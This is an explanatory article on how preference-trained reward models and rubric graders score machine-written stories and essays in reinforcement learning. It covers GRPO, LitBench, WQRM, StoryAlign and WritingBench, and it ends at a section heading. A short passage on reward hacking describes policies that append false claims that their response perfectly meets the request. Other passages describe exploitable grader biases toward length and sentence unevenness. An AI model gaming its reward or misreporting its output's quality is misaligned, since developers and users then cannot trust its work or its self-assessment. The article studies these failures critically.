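# Preference-trained reward models and explicit rubric graders for training language models to write

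## What are preference-trained reward models and rubric graders?

A language model can learn to write better stories, essays or advertising copy through reinforcement learning. It produces drafts, a grader scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short script can do the grading by checking the answer against a key or running the code against tests. Stories have no answer key, and two entirely different stories can both be good responses to the same prompt, but the training algorithm still needs a numerical score for each.

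Developers get the reward for each text from one of two kinds of grader. A preference-trained reward model learns from records of which of two texts people preferred, then predicts preferences for new texts. A rubric grader is a language model that marks a draft against a written list of criteria, much as a teacher uses a marking scheme, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. People might do either job better, but they could not grade as many texts as training requires. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from sets of about 20,000 medical and scientific prompts, so a single pass over one set produces about 320,000 texts to grade.

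### How a score changes the model

The model in training is the policy, and each draft it samples for a prompt is a rollout. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and measures each against the rest of its group. The measure is the advantage, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, write as follows:

advantage = (reward of this draft − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

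Suppose four drafts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes the words of the two higher-scoring drafts more likely and those of the two lower-scoring drafts less likely. To limit the change, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain by moving the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from the model that training started with.

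Adding 100 to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change the advantages. So a grader only needs to rank the drafts for one prompt and space their scores sensibly, without measuring absolute quality. If every draft gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. The whole draft shares one advantage, so training reinforces or discourages a good opening and a bad ending together.

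### Learning a number from human choices

The standard preference-trained grader is a scalar reward model, which reads one text and outputs a single number. Its training data are preference pairs: two texts for the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Nobody ever assigns a text a score. The numbers come out of the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into ratings, which assumes that

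probability that people prefer A to B = sigmoid(reward of A − reward of B)

The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of chosen text − reward of rejected text)

If the chosen text leads by 0.8, the loss is 0.37. If it trails by 0.8, the loss is 1.17, and the correction to the model is more than twice as strong. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it.

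In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built such models for short fiction. They took a pretrained language model, attached a linear layer to its last hidden state (the vector the network computes after reading the text), and fine-tuned all the weights so that the layer's output served as the reward. The training pairs came from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts, and the preferred story in each pair was the one with clearly more upvotes. The model scores each story separately, and the two scores are compared only in the training loss.

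This construction has two limits. First, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and since both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, nothing in training makes a 1.2 for a sonnet mean the same as a 1.2 for a ghost story. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which also compares drafts within a prompt. Second, the model learns to predict the votes of the particular people who supplied its training data, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

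### Adding up a rubric

A rubric, in the definition that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use, is a structured set of criteria that may describe several levels of performance on each. A per-prompt rubric belongs to one writing task: a rubric for a product launch email might ask for the launch date, and a rubric for an elegy would not. The usual reward is a weighted average:

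reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each s is the draft's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues weighted criteria by label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. They phrased pitfall criteria so that a draft earns credit for avoiding the fault.

Some developers instead give faults negative weights. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds credit for each fault a draft avoids, while the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts each fault it commits and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the two formulas measure the same quantity on different scales for any single prompt. GRPO removes the difference in scale, so the advantages differ only where clipping takes effect, for instance when several bad drafts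 are all clipped to zero.

Rubric graders can mark each criterion as met or not met, or allow degrees in between, and the choice matters. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues that pass/fail marks discard information about how well a response met each criterion, and recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. His tests used answers to mathematics and science problems. Evidence from research reports, which are closer to ordinary writing, favors binary grades. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), language-model judges matched human annotators with a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights each category equally) of 0.72 to 0.76 on two grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 on three. Some of that gap arises because three categories offer more ways to disagree than two. But the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that strong models disagreed more with each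 other, and with human experts, over the middle verdict, "partially satisfied", than over the other verdicts. Its developers therefore converted three-level verdicts into binary ones before training.

A middle grade carries information, but judges assign it unreliably. For prose, the information may well be worth the noise, because most competent drafts partly meet a criterion such as "vivid imagery". A binary judge could pass all of them, in which case the criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group and gives GRPO no training signal.

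A developer also chooses how much of the rubric the judge reads at once. Gunjal and colleagues compared two arrangements. In "explicit aggregation", the judge marks each criterion separately and the formula combines the marks. In "implicit aggregation", the judge reads the whole rubric in one call and returns an overall rating, so it weighs the criteria itself. An intermediate arrangement asks for all the separate marks in one call and then applies the formula.

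The argument for grading each criterion in a separate call is that it avoids the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion as its main mode for this reason. There is direct evidence that judging criteria together changes the verdicts, though it comes from medicine rather than writing. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations with the criteria separate and with them together. About 89% of individual verdicts were the same in both conditions, but the complete set of verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, because a single changed verdict among ten or so criteria makes the sets differ. Random variation can't explain these changes, since repeated runs of the same judgment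 agreed at least 98% of the time.

On essays, the halo effect seems weaker in language models than in human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with two human raters who had scored the same traits on two public essay sets. The median halo among the models was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Separate calls for each criterion also don't automatically train a better policy. In medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from a single overall rating, and they described fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

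### One pair of stories, two graders

For example, a prompt might ask for a short story, in the second person, about a lighthouse keeper's last night on duty. The policy writes two stories, and a scalar reward model scores story A 1.2 and story B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that people prefer A to B.

A rubric grader then marks both stories from 1 to 10 on five equally weighted criteria.

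| Criterion | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the premise | 9 | 8 |
| Keeps to the second person | 3 | 9 |
| Has a turn in the plot | 9 | 6 |
| Uses concrete imagery | 8 | 7 |
| Earns its ending | 9 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7.6** | **7.2** |

The scalar result predicts which story readers would prefer and how lopsided the choice would be. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 69% is the chance that a reader would pick A, not a rating of A's quality. The developer can't tell from this number whether A leads because of its plot twist, its polish or its extra 200 words, or whether the model detected that A doesn't stay in the second person.

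The rubric shows that slip, which a developer who cares about instructions would want to know about. But the table doesn't show how many people would choose A, and the 0.4-point lead does not convert into a probability. If A is also very funny, the humor doesn't affect the reward because no criterion covers it.

The average also loses information that is in the table. A broke an explicit instruction and still won because four strong marks made up for one bad one, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. The winner can also change with the scoring rule, even when the judge's opinion of the stories stays the same. If the second-person criterion is given triple weight, B wins 7.7 to 6.3. If the marks are converted to pass/fail, B wins five criteria to four with a pass mark of 6, but A wins four to three with a pass mark of 7.

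Criteria with equal weights can still affect the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad writing by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. If a judge tends to give 9s and 3s for point of view but only 8s and 7s for imagery, imagery has very little effect on the reward, even if the two criteria have equal weights.

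Under GRPO, a change in weights that shifts scores by only a few tenths of a point can reverse the direction of training if it flips the order of these two stories. If they were the entire group, the higher-scoring story would have an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the gap was 0.4 points or 4.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that comparing total criterion marks yields a preference, but a preference cannot be turned back into criterion marks. However, a preference derived this way reflects the rubric, and whether people share it is an empirical question. Rubric marks therefore don't necessarily contain all the information in a human preference.

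### Two questions that sort the designs

A grader's standard can come from human choices or written criteria, and this is a separate matter from how the grader produces its verdict. Some preference-trained models output more than a bare number, and some graders that write critiques don't follow a rubric.

A generative reward model produces its verdict as text: perhaps a single token (the unit of text a language model outputs), perhaps a long critique. A pairwise reward model reads two texts together and says which is better. One model can be both. The main designs for writing fall out like this:

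| Grader | Source of the standard | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, scalar model | Human choices (upvotes) | One number for each story, read alone |
| Fein and colleagues, generative model | Human choices (upvotes) | One token, "A" or "B", after reading both stories |
| Fein and colleagues, generative model with reasoning | Human choices, with rationales generated by GPT-4.1 | Written reasoning, then "A" or "B" |
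| Jia and colleagues, pairwise model | Preference pairs, plus written principles | Criteria, weights and critique, then two scores from 0 to 10 |
| Wu and colleagues, critic | Written criteria for each prompt | A score from 1 to 10 with a reason, for one criterion at a time |

The model from Jia and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into the grid. Its output looks like rubric grading: the prompt supplies general standards, such as following instructions and relevance, and the model adds its own criteria for the task, assigns weights that sum to 100%, compares the two texts and gives each a score. But it writes the task-specific criteria only after seeing both texts, and its own reinforcement learning rewarded it when it scored the preferred text of an in-house pair higher, so preferences determined which critiques were rewarded. Because the model scores texts only in pairs, it also can't supply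 a standalone score for the GRPO formula. Jia and colleagues therefore pick one rollout at random as a reference and give each of the others +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

The last row of the table is a rubric grader, though people misclassify it more often than any other row. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) have a language model write five criteria for each writing task, each with descriptions for the score bands 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 9–10. Their critic, a small grader built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, scores the response on each criterion, and the final score is the average. They fine-tuned the critic on 50,000 instances collected using language models, so it imitates a larger rubric grader but takes less compute to run. People can mistake it for a model of human preferences because Wu and colleagues also report how often it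 agrees with human annotators, but they used the human comparisons to check the evaluation method, not to train the critic.

If a preference-trained model scores writing oddly, the developer should look at the people who gave the preferences and the pairs they compared. Odd scores from this critic probably come from the criteria or the language models that supplied its training scores. Its developers also have to test whether it agrees with people, since it was never trained to. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes much the same method for a system that writes research reports. A strong model first scored reports against rubrics and explained its scores, and the developers then trained a dedicated judge on those labels.

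### Measuring a grader, and the ways it fails

**Held-out accuracy** is how often a grader picks the text that people preferred, measured on preference pairs not used in training. Guessing gives 50%. The measure works for every design in the table. A scalar model or rubric grader scores the two texts separately, and the text with the higher score counts as its pick.

**Length bias** is a grader's tendency to favour longer texts regardless of quality. It can come from the data. In Fein and colleagues' original story pairs, the chosen story was the longer one 65.25% of the time, so a model could have beaten chance by always picking the longer story. They discarded pairs until the longer and shorter stories were chosen equally often.

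**Position bias** is a pairwise grader's tendency to favour the text shown first, or the one shown second. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score around 60% of the time. Shuffling the order stops the bias from favouring one side across a whole test, but it may still make individual verdicts wrong. Graders that read one text at a time don't have this bias.

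**Reward hacking** happens when the policy raises its measured reward without improving the writing, or while making it worse. Jia and colleagues describe writing models that append long explanations claiming that the response perfectly meets the user's request, even when it does not. Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal this, because the test pairs stay fixed while the policy keeps producing new texts, some unlike any in the test.

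## How well do models trained on writing preferences predict human choices?

Given two short stories by human writers, the best preference-trained models pick the one readers preferred about 78% of the time. Agreement is usually lower on machine-written text, which is all that a policy produces. A model that predicts one group of readers' choices well can do no better than guessing on another group's.

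### Turning votes into labels

The 78% comes from LitBench, the collection of story pairs that Fein and colleagues drew from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with more than a million stories. Votes are free and plentiful, but a story can win them for reasons that have nothing to do with its prose. A story that goes up an hour after the prompt has longer to collect votes than one that goes up the next day. With so many stories available, Fein and colleagues could afford to throw most of them away. They kept only pairs that met these conditions:

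- Both stories have at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The winner leads by at least 25% of its own vote count. Since no loser has fewer than 10 votes, no winner has fewer than 14.
- The winner appeared after the loser, so it won despite having less time to collect votes.
- The longer story wins only half the time. This is the pruning against length bias mentioned earlier, for which they sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length.

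These rules left 43,827 training pairs from 50,309 stories and 2,480 test pairs from 3,543 stories. The test stories average 550 words. All the training stories predate 2023 and the test stories date from 2023 or later, so no story is in both sets. The later dates also make it less likely that the language models used as untrained judges were pretrained on the test stories.

| Grader | Accuracy on the LitBench test pairs |
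|---|---|
| Scalar model, trained (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative model, trained, answers at once (Qwen, 7 billion) | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Generative model, trained, reasons first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error on 78% is about 1.6 points, so the lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't due to chance. The untrained judges were also tested fairly. Fein and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and chose a prompt for each model family by testing several on 500 training pairs. In some of those prompts, they asked directly which story would get more upvotes. But all these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better, so a current model might well close the gap.

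Training helped small models a lot. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 8 points above chance, while a trained one of the same size scored 28 points above. The generative model that answers with a single token barely improved with size, so a version with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters would do nearly as well as a larger one.

Surprisingly, reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when the question is one of taste. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to imitate rationales from GPT-4.1, which gets only 70% of the pairs right, so those rationales may not describe why voters liked a story. Larger versions of the reasoning model did somewhat better, reaching 74%. Judges' verdicts were correct more often, by 14.8 points, when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features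 of the explanations made little difference.

### What a model learns when the filters come off

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a scalar model with 1 billion parameters on two less filtered versions of the data and evaluating it on the same test pairs. Both versions were much larger than the filtered set but led to lower accuracy. Without the timing rule, there were 395,000 pairs, about nine times as many as in the filtered set, and accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but no length balancing, there were 1.03 million pairs, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually scored the longer story higher.

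Posting time and length affect a reward model differently. The model isn't given posting times, so without the timing rule, many stories are labeled "chosen" merely because they were posted early, and those labels are mostly noise to the model. But it can detect length, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't distinguish length from valid reasons to score a story higher. The timing rule may even have added to the length bias, since long stories take longer to write and so tend to be posted later.

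The test pairs went through the same filters as the best training set, so part of that set's advantage may come from its similarity to the test pairs. The 1.03 million pairs also skipped the 10-vote minimum, so the two training sets differ in more than one way. Neither point explains the length bias, which appeared on test pairs where length doesn't predict which text people preferred.

Balancing a dataset removes only the spurious patterns that someone thought to balance. In the March 2026 version of LitBench, Fein and colleagues looked for others with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair of stories using a few learned features. A language model then put the features into words, and a linear model used them to predict the winner. It got 61.2% of held-out pairs right, so the features explain some of what voters liked, but far from all of it. Stories did better with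 detailed inner thoughts, references to themselves, dark wit in dialogue and warm family scenes, and worse with long passages about the history of an invented world.

Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes reflect literary quality, and some of these features sound like things a writing teacher would mention. But the largest weight they list is a penalty on sustained first-person narration. Avoiding first person is at best a convention of one forum, and rewarding it would push a policy away from the obvious way to write a diary entry or a dramatic monologue.

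The researchers also read 50 pairs of stories themselves. Winners often had a twist or a good punchline, while losers were often dry, confusing or had too many characters. Some losing stories had bad grammar or were incoherent, but these flaws didn't generally explain why they lost.

### From human stories to machine-written ones

A reward model's 78% accuracy at choosing between two Reddit stories by different people is only indirect evidence of how well it would rank drafts in training. Those drafts all come from a single policy, in the same voice, and nearly all are fluent.

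Fein and colleagues tested the harder task of predicting which AI-written stories people prefer. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, scored the stories with their 8-billion-parameter scalar model, and selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the Reddit stories, performed at chance on this task. The published version reports 56.4% and 43.6% instead, and leaves the 78%, 73% and 72% figures unchanged.

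Agreement of 56% is weak for a reward. Readers compared the model's highest- and lowest-scored stories out of 64, where the difference in scores is largest, but training also uses the smaller differences. Readers' choices would presumably be closer to an even split on two drafts with middling scores. The sample is also small. Forty pairs with 10 to 13 readers each give 400 to 520 judgments, so the standard error is at least 2 percentage points, and more if judgments of the same pair are correlated.

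The fall from 78% to 56% overstates the model's loss of accuracy, by an unknown amount. The 78% measures agreement with the pooled votes of many people, while the 56% measures agreement with individual readers, who disagree with each other. If exactly 56% of readers had preferred the model's choice on each of the 40 prompts, the model would have matched the majority on all 40. Even so, a policy trained on this reward would be optimized for preferences that an individual reader shares only slightly more than half the time.

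### Learning from what professionals change

One response is to collect preferences about machine-written text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses LAMP, a dataset of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers edited. The paragraphs run from 150 to 400 words and cover fiction and non-fiction. Each edited paragraph counts as preferred to its original, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

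Edits are efficient labels because an edited paragraph differs from its original in about eight places, each of which a professional thought worth changing. Two Reddit stories for the same prompt differ in plot, characters, voice and everything else, so a vote between them doesn't show which difference mattered. Chakrabarty and colleagues needed only 1,000 edited pairs for training.

The best version of the resulting Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) builds on ModernBERT-Large, a comparatively small network that processes text but doesn't generate it. One output predicts the score of a single paragraph, and another predicts which of two paragraphs is better. Training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone.

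To test WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. Experts judged four of the datasets and crowd workers judged the fifth. WQRM scored 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

WQRM's 74.3% is a plain average over the five datasets, which differ greatly in size. Weighting every pair equally lowers it to 70%. On Synthetic Mirror, which pairs human text with machine text, WQRM scored 99.8%. A commercial detector of machine-written text, which had no training in judging quality, scored 100%, while GPT-4o scored 7.5% because it nearly always picked the machine text. A model can therefore do well on this dataset just by telling human text from machine text, which doesn't help it rank drafts that all come from one policy. On the other four datasets, WQRM averages 68%.

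A test with nine professional writers, recruited through the mailing lists of graduate writing programmes, provides more relevant evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to generate 100 drafts in literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. A fine-tuned model produced 20 edits of each draft, and WQRM scored them. The researchers discarded any edit that scored below its draft, then showed writers the original draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the original 2.26.

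Overall, WQRM and the writers agreed on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Under GRPO, a trivial gap in score can produce as large an advantage as a wide gap, so when all the drafts score within half a point of each other, the policy is learning from a signal that predicts a writer's choice only slightly better than chance.

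WQRM does better here than the LitBench model did on machine-written stories, but the task was also easier. The model that wrote the edits had learned from the same professional edits as WQRM, so the texts differed only in ways that WQRM's training covered. WQRM may be less accurate when comparing two drafts of a story with different plots.

WQRM's scale is also limited at the top, because its training data contained only machine-written paragraphs and repaired versions of them. Before using it to compare language models with good authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, to which they assigned scores of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, to which they assigned 7.5. After retraining, the median score was 8.9 for award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. The ranking is believable,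 but it partly reflects the scores the researchers chose.

### Manufacturing a hundred thousand pairs

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) created most of the story preferences in *StoryAlign* because they wanted more than they could get from professional writers, who are expensive, or from Reddit, which is only one forum.

| Method | Pairs | Chosen story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human stories from Douban, a Chinese website | about 6,000 | The one with more readers | The one with fewer readers |
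| Rewriting | about 30,000 | A human story | A language model's deliberately damaged version |
| Guided continuation | about 10,000 | A continuation by a model that could see the human original | A continuation by a model that couldn't |
| Machine labelling | the rest, about 54,000 | The machine-written story that a language model picked | The other one |

Only about 6% of these pairs record reader behavior. The others depend on the assumptions that human stories are better than damaged copies, that seeing part of the original improves a continuation, and that language models can label each other's work. Xia and colleagues checked the first two assumptions on 20 samples each.

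The guided continuations fix a problem with the researchers' first approach, which paired human-written stories with machine-written ones and marked the human story as chosen. Training converged quickly, but the resulting model picked the right story out of four less than 30% of the time, when guessing gives 25%. It had probably learned surface signs of human authorship, much as the models trained on unbalanced Reddit data learned length. A machine writes both guided continuations, so the model can't use those signs to tell them apart.

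The two StoryReward models are scalar reward models trained on the full dataset. They were tested on a new benchmark, StoryRMB, which has 1,133 items, each with one chosen story and three rejected ones. The version built on Qwen3-8B identified the chosen story 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 53.5% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The version built on Llama scored 61.4%, below both GPT-4o and Grok-3, so training on this dataset doesn't guarantee a good reward model. These figures aren't comparable with LitBench's, because finding the chosen story among four is harder than picking the better of two.

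The labels in StoryRMB are also less purely human than the figure suggests. In 509 items, a person wrote the chosen story, and annotators (students of English) confirmed that it was the best of the four. In another 230, the annotators themselves ranked machine-written stories. For the remaining 394, four language models ranked the stories and a person checked the result, but the machine ranking stood whenever that person couldn't decide. An existing method of scoring stories with a language model matched 94% of the labels on items with only machine-written stories, but 54% on items with a human story. The gap is more likely to arise because language models tend to agree with labels that language models helped to produce than because the method is so much better at judging machine prose.

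StoryReward's advantage is clearest when one of the four stories is human-written. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it lags when all four are machine-written, and suggest that good, similar machine-written stories remain hard to tell apart. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to compare stories like these.

A second experiment is more encouraging. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N drafts and a grader keeps the one it scores highest. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled any disagreements. Several reward models then each picked a story. Against each rival, fewer than 30% of StoryReward's picks ranked below the rival's. This test is much closer to training conditions than a Reddit test, because all 16 stories came from one policy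 and people ranked them. But it shows only that StoryReward chose better than other reward models, some of which do badly on stories, so it may not often pick the best story of the 16.

The readers' behaviour mattered little to accuracy. When the researchers replaced the Douban pairs with pairs that ranked a larger model's story above a smaller model's, accuracy on StoryRMB fell from 75.0% to 73.9%. Replacing the damaged rewrites had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 69.9%, although there were five times as many of them. The researchers also found that the Qwen version picks stories with more very short and very long sentences than the stories humans approved. They suspect that it treats this unevenness as a sign of quality because human writing has more of it, but a policy could imitate the unevenness quite easily.

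### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Generative reward models can explain their choices, but the evidence on whether this makes them more accurate is mixed. On LitBench, training a model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy by six points. A Llama 3.1 70B model trained on WQRM's data to pick the better paragraph scored 57.6% on the Writing Quality benchmark, and 67.3% when it also learned to write a rationale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales, following examples by two professional writers. The difference may be due to the amount of data, because rationales could add information that the labels in WQRM's 1,000 pairs can't, while a model trained on LitBench's more than 43,000 pairs would need them less.

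*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a different weakness. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can write a bad critique and still choose the right one. Training that rewards only the right verdict then reinforces the bad critique too. *EnGRICH* addresses this by checking the critique against points that a person would have raised.

They started with 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came with critiques by human annotators. A large language model turned the human critiques into lists of key points, and a helper model learned to write similar lists for pairs that had no critique. During training, a second helper compares each critique by the reward model with the list and labels every point as matched, missing or incorrect. The score for the critique is

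critique score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67, because misstating a point adds twice as much to the denominator as omitting it. The reward model receives no reward for a wrong verdict, regardless of its critique. For a right verdict, it receives 1 plus a bonus proportional to the critique score. If every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the tied rewards provide no training signal, so the model revises one attempt using a list of the points it missed, without seeing the correct verdict. The helpers are needed only during training.

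On LitBench, the method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 62.8% to 65.7% and Gemma3-12B's from 67.0% to 69.6%. Training the same models on correct verdicts alone gave 63.3% and 66.7%, so rewarding the critiques added 2.4 and 2.9 points. But direct preference optimization, a simpler method that learns directly from preferred and rejected outputs, brought Gemma to 69.3%, about six test pairs short of 69.6%.

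These newer results remain well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reported, even though Li and colleagues included LitBench training pairs in their mixture. The mixture also covered code, mathematics, safety and general assistance, and the method improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks they used. A developer who only needs to predict votes on Reddit stories would still do better with a plain scalar model trained on many Reddit stories. The method's gains were larger on the crowd-judged part of the Writing Quality benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2% for Qwen and from 59.6% to 65.2% for Gemma.

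### Does one group's taste predict another's?

LitBench records what Reddit voters enjoyed, LAMP records what professional writers wanted to fix, and LM Arena, the crowd-judged part of the Writing Quality benchmark, records which of two chatbot answers ordinary users preferred. StoryReward's training data mostly record language models' judgments, plus a rule that human stories are better. If these datasets were all noisy measurements of the same writing quality, a model trained on one should do reasonably well on the others.

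In an appendix to the published paper, Fein and colleagues report testing their best model on all five Writing Quality datasets, so it can be compared with WQRM.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Judges | LitBench model | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | Experts | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and machine, or two machine | Experts | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| LAMP test set | Machine, with and without human edits | Experts | 47.8% | 72.6% |
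| Style Mimic | Two human | Experts | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Two machine | Crowd | 53.8% | 51.0% |

The LitBench model is right on 52% of all pairs, where guessing would score 50%, so it cannot reliably distinguish a machine-written paragraph from the same paragraph after a professional has improved it. Fein and colleagues fairly point out that edited machine drafts differ greatly from complete stories written by people.

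The exception is Style Mimic, which pairs a passage by an award-winning author with a writing student's imitation of it, so humans wrote both. The LitBench model, trained on Reddit upvotes, and WQRM, trained on professional edits, score almost the same here. Votes on amateur fiction therefore seem to carry some information about literary prose, but they are a less reliable guide when the text comes from a language model.

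Professional taste doesn't predict what the crowd prefers either. WQRM performs at chance on LM Arena, where Chakrabarty and colleagues got 59.6% from o3 without any training on writing preferences. Li and colleagues got 65.2% there from Gemma trained on a broad mixture of preferences about different tasks. General preferences also carry over to Reddit to some extent. In their tests, UltraRM-13B, a public general-purpose reward model, matched 69.8% of LitBench's labels.

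Xia and colleagues measured WQRM's worst result, 24.0% on StoryRMB, which is slightly below chance. Differences in taste can't fully explain this score. WQRM picked the human text almost every time on Synthetic Mirror, and the chosen story in StoryRMB is human-written in 45% of the items, so always picking the human-written story would have scored at least 45%. WQRM was trained on single paragraphs and may not work on whole stories.

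Every comparison in the table has the same problem, because the datasets differ in their judges, the kind of text and usually its length. None of these studies had Reddit voters, crowd workers and professional writers judge the same pairs, which would be needed to separate differences in the judges' taste from differences in the text. A developer can still test whether a reward model suits a particular policy by asking the intended readers to choose between pairs of that policy's drafts and comparing their choices with the model's. About 350 pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 65% to within five points.

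## How well do rubrics written for each prompt predict human choices?

In the main test on writing, graders that used criteria written for each prompt agreed with human annotators on 79% to 87% of comparisons. The same language models agreed less often when they used one fixed rubric for every prompt. But the pairs in that test were probably easy to tell apart. On harder pairs from other fields, judges that write their own criteria pick the preferred response at most about 60% of the time, while most of them exceed 80% when people write the criteria. The judges seem to have more trouble choosing criteria than applying them.

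### From a query to a score

The published version of WritingBench has 1,000 queries in Chinese and English, covering 100 kinds of writing, from patents and court judgments to slogans and poems. Language models drafted the queries, 30 annotators collected source material such as financial statements, and five experts revised the results.

Wu and colleagues have Claude 3.7 write five criteria for each query from the query alone, with descriptions of what each score range means. Annotators then check that the criteria are reasonable and harmless. The judge marks a response on one criterion at a time, giving a whole number from 1 to 10 and a reason that refers to specific passages. The response's score is the average of its five marks.

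The score is the average of five equally weighted whole-number marks, so it changes in steps of 0.2. Wu and colleagues chose five criteria because many other evaluations use that number. Every prompt gets five, so a request for a birthday greeting has as many criteria as one for a tender document with a dozen requirements. Several of the tender's requirements have to share a criterion or go unmarked.

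Each response needs five judgments, which take a lot of compute with a large model, so Wu and colleagues trained a small critic to make them. In the published version, the critic learned from about 155,000 instances, up from the original 50,000. Claude 3.7 scored them all without human annotators, so the critic learned to apply Claude's criteria as Claude interprets them.

The critic's 155,000 training instances use WritingBench's own queries and criteria. The benchmark has 1,000 queries with five criteria each, so the critic trained on an average of 31 marked responses per criterion. High agreement on WritingBench queries is therefore weak evidence of how well the critic would mark responses to new prompts with unfamiliar criteria, which a developer would need it to do when training a model.

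Scores fell sharply between the two versions, from 7.95 to 6.35 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6.35 to 4.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. The set of queries changed too, but a drop of this size suggests that a score of 8 has no fixed meaning. That matters little under GRPO, which only compares drafts for the same prompt. The ranking matters more, and two configurations of Claude 3.7 come first in the published version. Claude 3.7 may have been the best writer of the 17 models tested, but it also wrote the criteria and supplied the critic's training scores, and a judge may give higher scores to prose like its own.

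### The test against human annotators

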